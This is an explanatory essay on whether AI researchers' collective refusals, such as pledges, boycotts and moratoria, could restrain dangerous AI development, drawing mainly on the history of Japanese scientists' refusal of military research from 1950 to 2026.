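# Can Scientists' Collective Refusal Restrain Dangerous AI Development?

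## What a collective refusal is and how it could restrain AI

A collective refusal is an agreement, or sometimes only a shared expectation, among researchers not to do, publish, or take money for a certain kind of work. Scientists have tried this several times in the past century. Physicists withheld results on nuclear fission early in the Second World War, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, and Japanese academics avoided military research for decades after 1950.

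Collective refusal appeals to people who worry about AI because so few organisations build the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which tracks the industry, puts the number at "a handful of companies and research labs". One of them is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It had about 5,300 employees, including non-researchers, at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The leading companies also hire from one small pool of people, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes, and those people could in principle refuse to work for them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested this in 2019: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". It is much less clear whether enough of them would refuse, or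 whether their refusal would make a difference for long.

### What researchers can refuse

The most direct form of refusal is to decline the work. A milder form is to do the work but keep the results private, which helps only until someone else finds the same thing. Researchers can also turn down money from a particular source, such as a defence ministry, while leaving colleagues free to study the same subject with other funding. A refusal meant to be temporary is a moratorium, and in a well-designed one the researchers state in advance what would end it.

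A boycott targets an institution. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes how fifty signatories pledged in 2018 to end all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The pledge covered all of KAIST, including people who had nothing to do with weapons.

Asking a government for a ban or writing a letter that asks companies to stop differs from a collective refusal, because the people who ask need not withhold anything themselves. Thousands of people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter to AI developers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) names Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them. Nobody can tell from a signature alone what work, if any, the signatory would give up.

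Five terms are useful for judging a collective refusal. *Coverage* is the share of people able to do the work who join the refusal. If fifty engineers can design a certain guidance system and forty pledge not to, coverage is 80 per cent. *Defection* means doing the refused work while others abstain. One of the forty defects by taking a consulting job on the system, and so does one of the ten who never pledged. *Substitution* happens when someone or something else does the work, such as a foreign laboratory or software that has become able to do the engineers' job. *Funding pressure* is the incentive to accept money for refused work, and it is strongest when other money is short. A physics department that has just lost a third of its public grants will consider an offer from the army more seriously. *Dual use* means that the same research can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A program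 for spotting people in drone footage, for example, can find a lost hiker or a target for attack.

Defection and substitution overlap, but they call for different remedies. Colleagues can shame a defector they meet at conferences, but they can't shame a laboratory abroad in this way, and they can't put social pressure of any kind on a machine.

### What holds a refusal together

A refusal that lasts has usually become a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they believe that enough others in the group follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too, and may penalize them if they don't. A researcher may dislike weapons work for her whole career, but there is no refusal norm unless she believes that her colleagues also avoid it and would think less of her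 if she did it.

A norm of this kind has no legal force. Colleagues enforce it by disapproving of violators, declining to collaborate with them, and sometimes not hiring them. Many people also comply when nobody is watching, out of guilt or habit. Penalties work best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. AI research as a whole is no longer such a group. Its largest conference, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Far fewer people train the leading models, so a norm might still take hold among them.

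Members who punish a breach also lose something, such as a co-author, a friend or a future job, so each has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Norms can also collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community that a large band of thieves moves into. People stop expecting honesty and soon see no reason to practise it. Individuals differ in how much cheating they will tolerate before they abandon a norm, so a few early breaches can set off more.

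The underlying difficulty is the free-rider problem. Suppose that all AI researchers would be safer if none of them did a certain kind of work, but that the work pays very well. If the others abstain, the danger is mostly gone whether or not one more researcher joins them. If the others carry on, she gives up her career by abstaining and prevents nothing. Either way she does better by taking the job, and if everyone reasons like this, they all end up with the danger they wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this a "constraint" case, in which each person contributes by holding back, as with limiting pollution. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without him, but in a group of a thousand, each will look for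 an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

One partial remedy is a conditional pledge, which binds nobody until, say, 70 per cent of those able to do the work have signed. Then no one has to refuse alone, which matters a great deal to an employee. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate who left Anthropic over AI's threat to humanity and what the company was doing. It then describes how an employer may insist to a lone objector that this is the job, then threaten dismissal, which may be enough to make someone with a mortgage or a family give in. A company would have much more trouble replacing a thousand objectors in the same week than replacing one.

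All of this assumes that researchers agree about the danger, and many do not. Someone who thinks the work is safe, or that careful people should do it before careless ones do, is not free riding when she takes the job, and a conditional pledge offers her nothing she wants. For the most advanced AI, this disagreement may well be a bigger obstacle than selfishness.

### How refusal could restrain AI

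The most obvious way a collective refusal could restrain AI is through the labour market. Belfield argued that AI staff had bargaining power because demand for their skills exceeded supply, and because employers could neither replace them easily nor keep operating with only a few staff. He was cautious about how long this would last. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and universities were producing more graduates every year. Top researchers have remained scarce, though. Axios reported in August 2026 that a small group could still command extraordinary pay and choose among employers.

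A newer complication is that AI can do some of the work that refusing scientists would withhold. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. Over the same period, junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, since people cannot read everything that the agents produce. A walkout in 2026 would still be disruptive, perhaps more so per person than a few years earlier, but it is unclear how long that will remain true.

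Even a partial refusal can raise an employer's costs, because it must pay more to those still willing to do the work. But this may not slow a leading AI company much. Anthropic's personnel bill reached $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends so much less on salaries than on computing can raise them considerably before cost alone makes it stop.

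Stigma works more slowly. If researchers in a field look down on some kind of work, students choose other topics, and customers may object as well. Belfield thought Google was more exposed to this than Palantir, a data-analysis company, because Google depends on the general public and Palantir on a few large clients. Refusal can also delay work it cannot prevent. The value of the delay depends on whether anybody uses the time, for example to develop safeguards or pass a law.

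People who refuse can also warn the public, and insiders often know things that regulators do not. In 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. One reason to want such a right is that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which according to Belfield limit what workers can say in public even after they leave. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

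A collective refusal probably has the most lasting effect when it leads to a rule. In 2018 over 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Such a rule applies even to new recruits and employees who never objected. But management can rewrite it, whereas only a legislature can repeal a statute.

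An AI project can stop for many reasons other than refusal. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) sorted the reasons organisations drop AI systems into six groups, which include cost, legal worries and technical failure. Employee resistance is one entry within one group. Of the 91 abandoned systems they took from a public database of AI incidents, 77 were already in use when they were abandoned. The database mostly records deployed systems, so it would seldom include quiet decisions never to build something, which are the decisions a refusal norm would be most likely to influence.

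### Two kinds of dangerous work, and who does them

"Dangerous AI work" can mean military uses of AI, such as weapons that select their own targets. It can also mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which some researchers fear could cause a catastrophe. The case for refusing to work on one does not automatically apply to the other.

A refusal of military work can be narrow, with staff objecting to one customer or contract while the rest of the business goes on. Researchers also distinguish between military uses. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers on average opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons (−1.3, where −1 means "somewhat oppose"), barely opposed surveillance (−0.3) and slightly favoured logistics (0.5). If their own organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per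 cent said that they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent that they would speak out publicly. People may not do what they say they would in a hypothetical case, but Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products that they thought might harm society. Staff attitudes may have changed since. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI workers can steer what their companies build, but acknowledges some evidence that the large companies now do more military work with less resistance from staff.

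The suspect work at a frontier AI company is its main product, so there is no separate contract to turn down. An employee who refuses that work must usually resign or ask the company to give up its core business.

The people who would have to refuse are also different. Stanford HAI counted 95 "notable" AI models from 2025 in a database kept by Epoch AI. A model qualifies if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, had over a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 models, or 91.6 per cent, universities alone made one, and companies and universities together made five. OpenAI led with 19 models, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the count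 is not exhaustive. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", and the concentration is presumably greater among frontier models.

The pattern is nearly the opposite for published papers, with universities producing 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5 per cent. A refusal norm among academics could therefore cover most published AI research but almost none of the work of building frontier models, except in so far as universities train the people whom companies hire. A refusal confined to the United States would also leave much AI development capacity unaffected, since American institutions contributed to 50 of the notable models of 2025 and Chinese institutions to 30.

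### Questions for comparing refusals

Past refusals differ widely in their science and their politics. The same six questions make them comparable, with each other and with AI:

1. What did the researchers refuse: the work, its publication, or the money?
2. Whom did the refusal bind, and what share of the people able to do the work did they make up?
3. What enforced it?
4. Who, or what, could do the work instead?
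5. What followed, and would it have happened anyway?
6. How long did the refusal hold?

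## Japan's refusal of military research, 1950 to 2014

In 1950 the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), the body that represents the country's scientists, declared that its members would never take part in research for war. It repeated the declaration in 1967, and Japanese universities largely stayed out of weapons work until 2014. Companies did do weapons work, so it is hard to tell how much military research the refusal prevented and how much it left to others.

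### From wartime mobilisation to the statement of 1950

During the Second World War the Japanese state put most of its scientists to military use. In 1943 a national research council set up a committee to mobilise them, followed by subcommittees on acoustic weapons, electronic weapons and jet propulsion. When materials ran short, another subcommittee looked for ways to arm the whole population with makeshift weapons. The physicist Michiji Konuma described this in an interview with the newspaper Akahata, published in English by Japan Press Weekly as *Science Council of Japan established based on remorse over wartime cooperation* (2017).

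Accounts differ on how much choice the scientists had. Konuma (2016), in *軍事研究と日本物理学会、そして日本学術会議*, argues that they had almost none, since the few who criticised the war effort were regarded as traitors. But Low (1999), in *Science and civil society in Japan*, describes at least one leading physicist, Yoshio Nishina, who sought military support. Nishina raised money in the 1930s by pointing to the military potential of physics. During the war he took part in Japan's atomic bomb project and courted the military to protect his own plans and his students' careers. In 1949 he became a vice-president of the SCJ. Some of the post-war remorse therefore came from people who had benefited from military funding and knew how it worked.

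The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law creating the SCJ in 1948. The law's preamble committed the new body to Japan's "peaceful reconstruction" (Odanaka, *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, 2025). Researchers elected the 210 members, who first met in January 1949. According to Low, the government feared a left-wing takeover, so it proposed an independent council whose advice it could seek but need not follow. The SCJ could therefore declare what it liked but could not make anybody comply.

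On 28 April 1950 the SCJ's general assembly adopted its statement. The members recalled the remorse they had expressed at the founding, hoped that the calamity of war would never return, and declared their "firm determination" never to engage in research for military purposes, as The Japan Times (2017) translates it. The Japanese text, reprinted in Science Council of Japan (2018), refers instead to research "for the purpose of war". The members did not define war, but the historian of science Shigeo Sugiyama (2017), who read the record of the debate, concludes in *日本学術会議の「2017年声明」を考える* that they tacitly meant every war, including one of self-defence.

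The Japanese scientists who supported refusal reasoned that, since scientists had developed poison gas in the First World War and the atomic bomb in the Second, governments could not fight such wars if scientists withheld their labour. The British physicist J. D. Bernal had argued after the First World War that war would be impossible if all scientists opposed it. Mituo Taketani, who had been assigned to work on uranium separation for the army's bomb project, thought that a refusal could help to prevent war if scientists took it seriously. Sugiyama stresses that these men worried mainly about what military research did to society, and much less about what it did to universities.

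The promise also required little of them when they made it, because Japan had no armed forces in April 1950. The Korean War broke out two months later, the government created a police reserve that August, and by 1954 the reserve had grown into the Self-Defense Forces. The SCJ's assembly voted down several similar declarations in the early 1950s, so its members were probably less united than the 1950 statement suggests.

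### American money and the statement of 1967

Money from the United States first tested the refusal. In September 1966 the Physical Society of Japan held an international conference on semiconductors in Kyoto, with the SCJ lending its name as a supporter. The organisers had accepted $8,000 from the US Army's research office for the Far East to pay for American participants' travel and lodging. Ono reports in *半導体国際会議と米軍資金の問題について* that the conference's executive committee decided to accept the money in April 1966 and that one of its officers signed an agreement with an American colonel in August. Konuma says that the Society's leaders, nearly all its members and the SCJ knew nothing about the funding, and that the conference accounts omitted it.

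On 5 May 1967, while the Vietnam War was escalating, the *Asahi Shimbun* broke the news that the US Army was funding Japanese institutions. Twelve days later the education ministry published a list of 96 grants made since 1959, worth $1.07 million (about ¥387 million) in total. Universities had received 73 of them. According to Honda's *軍資金導入問題について*, recipients had to file interim reports, credit the US Army in their papers, and let the American government use any patents and copyrights free of charge.

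These grants suggest that the 1950 statement had not settled whether Japanese researchers would refuse military money. Researchers at some of the best-known universities had taken it for eight years, and this became a scandal only after a newspaper reported it. Some of their colleagues must have known, since the contracts required a printed acknowledgement. Those colleagues either did not mind or did not think it was their place to object.

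The Physical Society responded before the SCJ did. At an extraordinary general meeting on 9 September 1967, its members declared the conference grant a breach of the 1950 statement. They also resolved that the Society would not accept aid from, or otherwise cooperate with, any armed forces, Japanese or foreign. They rejected a proposal to punish the people responsible.

The assembly of the Science Council of Japan (SCJ) discussed the question on 20 October, and the transcript the council has since published shows that members were uneasy. The draft before them included a warning that science might serve war whatever scientists intended, a mention of the US Army's grants, and a renewed pledge never to do research for the purpose of war, but no rule about whose money a scientist could take. Koji Fushimi, who had headed the Physical Society at the time of the conference, complained that a general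 principle was no longer enough. Physicists were quarrelling over whether they could accept money from the Asia Foundation, which an American magazine had linked to the CIA, or attend a joint Japanese-American science committee, and he wanted the SCJ to specify what was acceptable.

Members also disagreed about whom the statement would bind. Shiro Akabori said that he would never do military research himself, but that he could not support a text that restricted every scientist in the country. Yoichi Fukushima, who presented the draft, assured him that "we" meant only the members of the SCJ. Another member, Matsuura, wanted to address the statement to all Japanese scientists and to add a passage regretting that outsiders had exposed the grants. His amendment failed, and the assembly adopted the original by 93 votes to 42, with 13 abstentions. Not all the opponents were supporters of the military,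 since one explained afterwards that he had voted against the text because he preferred Matsuura's version.

Literally, then, the statement committed 210 people, but it mattered more widely because many academics regarded the SCJ as their parliament. Some 44,000 researchers could vote in its first election, and 240,000 could by the end of 1983. The Japan Times says the SCJ represents 840,000 people, but Konuma considers this misleading. The figure comes from a government count of everyone doing research, including weapons designers at the defence ministry, who hardly see the SCJ as representing them.

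### Enforcement by colleagues

The Physical Society did the most to put the principle into practice. It spent almost three years working out the details, including public hearings and a survey of all members, and had working rules from 1970. It refused subscriptions and conference fees paid from a military budget, though researchers could pay with their own money. When a member employed by a military institution offered a talk, a committee checked whether the talk was part of a military project. If a foreign partner put a military officer on the committee of a joint conference, the Society would withdraw unless the officer stepped down.

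The Society printed the 1967 resolution at the front of every conference programme, so members could hardly forget it, and each physicist knew what the others expected. Before signing agreements with its American, European and Korean counterparts in 1985, the Society obtained their promise to respect the resolution.

One rule required authors whose papers thanked a military funder to delete the acknowledgment or publish elsewhere. A physicist who deleted it could keep the grant, so the rule penalized disclosing military funding more than accepting it. It also hid the source of the money from readers, so colleagues lacked the evidence they would have needed to enforce anything stricter.

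Konuma also mentions that the Society never had to reject a talk submitted to its own meetings, although there were doubtful cases. The rules may have deterred people, or perhaps few physicists in Japan were doing military work that they could have presented.

The Society found enforcement tiring and gave much of it up in 1995. Its president had complained that decisions about joint events led to fierce arguments because nobody could draw a clear line. Under the new policy, the Society stopped printing the resolution, ignored acknowledgements, and objected to military money only when it paid for weapons research. Members at the deciding meeting, including the incoming president, said they needed more time, but the change passed on postal votes. Konuma regards this as the hollowing-out of the resolution. The strict form of the physicists' refusal had lasted about 28 years.

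### "Peaceful purposes" and the civilian-use rule

The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limited the use of atomic energy to peaceful purposes, and the law that set up the National Space Development Agency in 1969 did the same for space. These clauses applied to universities, but also to companies and the Self-Defense Forces, which no learned society could bind. In two important fields, the restriction therefore covered practically everybody in the country. Sugiyama sees the clauses as the scientists' resolve written into law. But people other than scientists also wanted such clauses, so the SCJ should not get all the credit.

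Politicians still had to decide what counted as peaceful, including whether a satellite telephone call by the Self-Defense Forces was a military use of space. Government and opposition gradually settled on a rule, known as the "generalisation theory", that the military could use a technology only once it was common in civilian life. The rule allowed communications satellites because ordinary businesses relied on them, but excluded reconnaissance satellites and nuclear-powered ships, which had no widespread civilian equivalent.

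To apply this rule, an official needed only to look at what civilians were already using, not at a scientist's motives or a funder's plans. The rule also prevented the military from being the first to use a new technology in these fields, however promising the research looked.

Dual use eventually defeated this rule, which depended on telling civilian and military technology apart. The limit moved along with civilian technology. If mapmakers and farmers come to depend on detailed photographs from space, the argument against a military camera in orbit becomes much weaker, although the camera is just as useful for war. Sugiyama thinks the rule worked reasonably well until about the 1980s, when weapons came to contain more and more civilian technology and interpretations of the space clause became, in his word, acrobatic.

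### The case of Ukichiro Nakaya

In 1952 Ukichiro Nakaya, a physicist at Hokkaido University famous for his studies of snow crystals, proposed to do research there with money from the US military. Most of the academic world objected. His critics said that research paid for by a military was military research, whatever its subject. Nakaya gave up on working at the university and ran his experiments at an institute under the transport ministry instead. The criticism stopped, although the US military still paid for the work.

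The critics had objected to the work because of the source of its funding, and that had not changed. Perhaps some of them felt that they had no say over a government laboratory, or lost interest. But Sugiyama finds the same attitude elsewhere. In 1959, Tadao Yanaihara, a former president of the University of Tokyo, opposed a plan to set up a department of weapons engineering there because, he said, universities existed to study basic theory. He said that applying the theory to particular purposes could be left to the institutes responsible for them.

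The members of 1950 had hoped to prevent war, but the critics achieved an unusual kind of substitution, in which Nakaya did the refused work himself in another building. If his results had any military value, the American military got it anyway. There are still good reasons to keep military work out of universities, such as the difficulty of combining secrecy with teaching and open publication, but they concern the welfare of universities rather than the prevention of war.

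The SCJ itself accepted military support when refusing it might have ended expeditions that its members wanted. Japan had suspended its Antarctic expeditions after 1961, partly because the coast guard's ship was old and helicopter pilots were scarce. The SCJ asked the government to resume the expeditions. In August 1963 the government agreed, but assigned transport to the Maritime Self-Defense Force. The SCJ's president, the physicist Sin-itiro Tomonaga, told the assembly that no other agency would provide it and that a refusal might end the expeditions. After two days of argument, the members accepted the arrangement. Particle theorists organised a protest, which more than 1,000 researchers eventually signed.

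Sugiyama observes that theoretical physicists tended to object more strongly to military help than scientists who did fieldwork. A theorist gave up nothing by refusing a naval icebreaker, while a geophysicist might lose years of data. He also doubts that military help did the harm its opponents predicted, and suspects that the Antarctic Treaty prevented it, because the treaty had already banned military bases and exercises on the continent.

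### How much of Japanese research the refusal covered

In 1950 it made some sense to think that academics could withhold their science from the state, because companies employed few researchers and the firms that had supplied the wartime military were only beginning to recover. By March 2005, according to Sugiyama's figures, universities employed 26.2 per cent of Japan's researchers and industry employed 67.3 per cent. Even if every academic had kept the promise to refuse military research, roughly three-quarters of the country's researchers would not have been bound by it.

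That percentage is only a rough measure of coverage. It includes some academics, and many company researchers, whose expertise would be of no use to a weapons designer, and it doesn't show how many academics felt bound by the promise to refuse military research. But it is clear enough that coverage fell. It would have fallen even if every academic had kept the promise, because industry hired so many researchers who had never made it.

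The defence ministry's technical institute relied openly on the skills of private companies and contracted out much of its research to them. By the 1980s, arms manufacturers boasted that they could build anything, given time and money. The ministry's research and development budget averaged nearly ¥140 billion a year over the first 17 years of this century, and its procurement budget paid for additional research and development.

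Some academics, meanwhile, kept taking American money. Sugiyama cites a press report that the US military gave at least ¥880 million to researchers at Japanese universities and public institutions over ten years from 2007, most of it from the Air Force. Kumie Inose, the historian who edited the SCJ's 1967 transcript, quotes the same newspaper's count of more than ¥800 million from the Air Force to at least 128 university researchers in the six years from 2010. These researchers were defecting if held to the principle that the Physical Society adopted in 1967, but many had probably done nothing wrong under the narrower reading that prevailed in the Society after 1995.

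The sums averaged ¥88 million a year, less than a thousandth of the defence ministry's research budget. Critics who wanted to reduce military research in Japan would have done better to look at companies, yet Sugiyama found hardly any public discussion of whether the ministry was spending its research money sensibly. He suspects that treating universities as a sanctuary made it easier to ignore what happened outside them.

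### Fewer weapons, or the same work elsewhere?

The best evidence that the refusal had an effect is that universities stayed out of defence research while the budget for it grew. The technical institute expanded quickly from 1987 and could have used the universities' many engineers. In most rich countries, one would expect some of a growing military research budget to go to universities. In Japan very little did, and peer disapproval is plausibly part of the reason.

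It is much harder to find a weapon that Japan lacked because academics refused to help. In 1982 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that Japanese industry could produce almost anything, and that after a political decision the country could become a medium-sized arms exporter practically overnight. If that was right, Japan had the expertise to make weapons despite the academics' refusal.

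The railgun, which fires a projectile by electromagnetic force, is a similar case. Japanese government laboratories began working on railguns around 1980 to create very high pressures for making new materials. The education ministry's space science institute used one to imitate meteorite impacts, and in 1991 it fired a one-gram projectile at 7.45 kilometres per second. Nobody in these projects had to break a promise to avoid military research. But Mitsubishi Heavy Industries thought it could apply its experience of building particle accelerator parts to railguns, and in 1989 the defence agency began to study the weapon with proposals from seven companies. It is unclear what came of that study, or how it relates to the railgun programme that the defence ministry began in 2017. Still, peaceful research had given a company skills that it then offered to the military, and a boycott of military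 money could not have prevented this.

Refusal may have slowed some projects, since companies had to do without academic help or find it informally. No one seems to have measured such a delay. The available evidence suggests that the refusal affected where military research was done far more than how much was done.

### Other reasons for Japan's restraint

Even the absence of universities from weapons work may owe less to the scientists than it appears. The constitution of 1947 renounced war, and opposition parties used it to contest each expansion of the armed forces, including the naval transport to Antarctica. The constitution's peace clause and the scientists' refusal both drew on the memory of defeat, so we cannot treat the clause simply as background to the refusal. But political parties, voters and courts upheld the constitution, while the SCJ's statements relied only on pressure from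 colleagues.

Small defence budgets also mattered, especially early on. In the late 1960s Japan had "virtually no military or space industry", according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Late 1960s*, and its chip makers worked on large computers and consumer electronics. An engineer could have a good career without working for a military customer. Academics could also turn to civilian research grants, on which the state was spending roughly ¥700 billion a year around 2016, about five times the defence ministry's whole research budget. Financial pressure to do military research was therefore weak for much of the period, though the American grants suggest it was never absent.

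American protection allowed Japan to concentrate on economic growth, as Low notes, and so reduced the demand for weapons of its own. But the United States also pressed Japan to rearm, and in a 1954 agreement Japan undertook to strengthen its defences. In 1983 the government decided to supply military technology to the United States. Although this decision concerned the military use of Japanese research, the SCJ, which had issued the statements of 1950 and 1967, said nothing about it. An SCJ committee drafted a statement of concern but dropped it because some members objected.

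These causes explain better than the refusal does why Japan did little military research in the early decades. They explain less well why universities kept their distance after the defence budget had grown, and here the scientists' own norm probably made a difference. The norm's strength is hard to judge, because the Japanese military offered academics little for most of those years. That changed in fiscal 2015, when the defence ministry opened a grant programme to universities.

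## How Japan's refusal weakened, 2015 to 2026

The defence ministry's technical institute began joint projects with universities and public laboratories in 2001 and had signed 32 agreements by January 2015, but it seldom paid its partners. Asonuma (2015), writing from inside the ministry in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み*, explains why this changed. The ministry's own researchers concentrated on developing equipment and relied on outsiders for the underlying science. As equipment came to draw on more civilian fields, they wanted a way to find promising ideas early and pay for them.

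University scientists largely stayed away from the resulting grants at first. They submitted 58 applications in the first year, but only nine a year in 2019 and 2020. Applications from universities then rose to 291 in 2026.

### How the grants work

The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the ministry's procurement arm, runs the programme. Every year it publishes a list of themes, and researchers at universities, public institutes and companies propose basic research that fits them. A committee of professors and other outside experts chooses the winners. ATLA's briefing for applicants, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), puts the largest grants at up to ¥2 billion over five years and the smallest at up to ¥13 million a year for three. These sums include overheads, normally 30 per cent of the direct costs. Overheads would make up about ¥460 million of the largest grant, which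 gives university administrators their own reason to want the money.

ATLA promises not to restrict publication, not to give researchers secret information and not to classify their results afterwards. Asonuma gives two practical reasons for this openness: basic research improves when other specialists can criticise it, and good academics, whose careers depend on publishing, would avoid a programme that prevented it. Grant holders must acknowledge the programme in their papers. Between 1970 and 1995 the Physical Society of Japan made its authors delete this kind of acknowledgement.

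The ministry's influence lies mainly in the choice of themes. When the programme began, ATLA's own researchers, about 600 people, suggested topics based on the equipment they expected to need. Ministry staff also scored the applications before the outside experts did, taking the ministry's plans into account. According to the 2026 briefing, the outside committee now judges every application on scientific and technical grounds, and usefulness for defence equipment is not among its criteria. But the themes, such as hypersonic flight and high-powered lasers, already limit the proposals to subjects useful for defence. An ATLA leaflet, *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内* (2025), describes the programme's aim as securing Japan's technological superiority, and excludes purely academic research that seeks only the truth.

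An ATLA researcher also advises each project. The agency says advisers cannot change a research plan against the scientist's will, and that they give instructions only to prevent fraud or misconduct. If a project produces promising results, ATLA can develop them for defence in a separate programme, which the original researcher can decline to join.

The 2026 list of 23 themes starts with AI and its uses, and also includes the control of several drones at once. ATLA does not promise to fund every theme, and the order may not mean anything. Similar topics were there from the start, in 2015, when the ministry invited proposals on picking out objects in images, perceiving scenes more as a human does, and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

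A project's title may reveal little about its eventual use, as the first university projects show. Toyohashi University of Technology won a grant for a sheet of very fine fibres that absorbs toxic gas, and Tokyo Institute of Technology won one for a small portable generator that runs on plant matter and other organic material. Tokyo Denki University was to improve how radar on a pair of drones detects moving targets. Both rescue services and armies could use all of these.

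### Twelve years of applications

The yearly figures up to 2025 come from ATLA's briefing and the defence ministry's release on the 2025 applications, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和7年度の応募状況について* (2025). The 2026 figures come from news reports, J-CAST News' *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎* (2026) and the Shinano Mainichi newspaper's editorial *大学と軍事研究* (2026). "Universities" here includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share. The years are fiscal years, which start in April, and the last budget figure comes from the government's draft budget.

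| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | All applications | University awards | All awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 | 0 | 14 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 | 3 | 20 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 | 3 | 21 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 | 2 | 21 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 | 5 | 23 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 | 1 | 24 |
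| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 | 5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 | 30 | 47 |

University applications fell most steeply in 2016, from 58 to 23, a year before the Science Council of Japan (SCJ) took a position on the programme. Academics were already arguing about the programme by then, but the low success rate may also have discouraged applicants. Only four of the 58 university proposals had succeeded, and companies and public institutes also applied less in 2016.

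Applications in 2017 are better evidence that the refusal still worked. The budget rose from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion that year. Applications from companies rose from 10 to 55, and those from public institutes from 11 to 27. University applications fell from 23 to 22, and then to nine by 2019. Universities needed research money at least as much as companies did, so something particular to universities was holding them back. The most plausible explanation is disapproval among colleagues, which the SCJ renewed in 2017.

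The ministry still spent the money, and of the 123 projects it approved from 2017 to 2022, companies led 62, public institutes 47 and universities 14. As in earlier decades, other people did the research that academics declined to do. The figures may understate academic participation, because they count only the institution that leads each project. ATLA names that institution but lets its partners stay anonymous, so a university can take part in a company's project without its students and staff finding out.

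After 2022, university applications roughly doubled or more than doubled every year. Eleven of the universities that won grants in 2026 had never won one before. Universities made 52 per cent of all applications that year, almost the same share as in 2015.

### The statement of 2017

Prompted by the ATLA programme, the SCJ had set up a committee in May 2016 to decide what to say about military research. The committee met 11 times and held a public forum. One of its 15 members was the SCJ's president, Takashi Onishi, who was also president of Toyohashi University of Technology and had approved its application in 2015. Critics called this a conflict of interest.

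On 24 March 2017 the SCJ's executive council adopted the *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which affirmed the SCJ's statements of 1950 and 1967. The statement objected that ATLA chose projects for their likely use in defence equipment, and that the agency's officials, rather than outside experts, monitored the work. It found "many problems" in the programme and asked for more civilian research funding instead. But it did not tell anyone to refuse the grants. It asked each university to set up a procedure for reviewing research that might count as military, and learned societies to write guidelines for their own fields.

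The committee's chair, the political scientist Atsushi Sugita, had wanted the whole assembly to vote because members and the public cared so much about the question. The executive council declined. Sugiyama cites a newspaper report that representatives of the engineers feared the assembly would quarrel and adopt nothing. The assembly had debated and voted in 1967, but it held no vote in 2017, so scientists could not look up how many of their colleagues supported the refusal. A norm depends on what people believe about that support.

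The committee also shifted the debate from where military research begins to whether a project is appropriate. Many academics had used the source of the money to decide what was military. The committee listed three kinds of research that might be military: research with a direct military aim, research paid for by a military body, and research whose results somebody could put to military use. In its view, a university should then ask whether the project was appropriate, which leaves open that some military research is appropriate and some civilian research is not. Sugita told the committee that it was not asking everyone to refuse ATLA's money. The physicist Yasushi Suto criticised this approach while the committee was still at work. He thought that no one could separate basic from defence research by content, so scientists should use the funder as a simple dividing line.

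Suto's rule would have been easier to enforce, because anyone can find out who paid for a project. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a project is appropriate, and a university that wants the grant will usually be able to judge that it is.

### Academic freedom instead of harm

The scientists of 1950 hoped their refusal would help prevent war, but in 2017 the SCJ argued mainly that military funding threatens the independence of research and the freedom to publish it.

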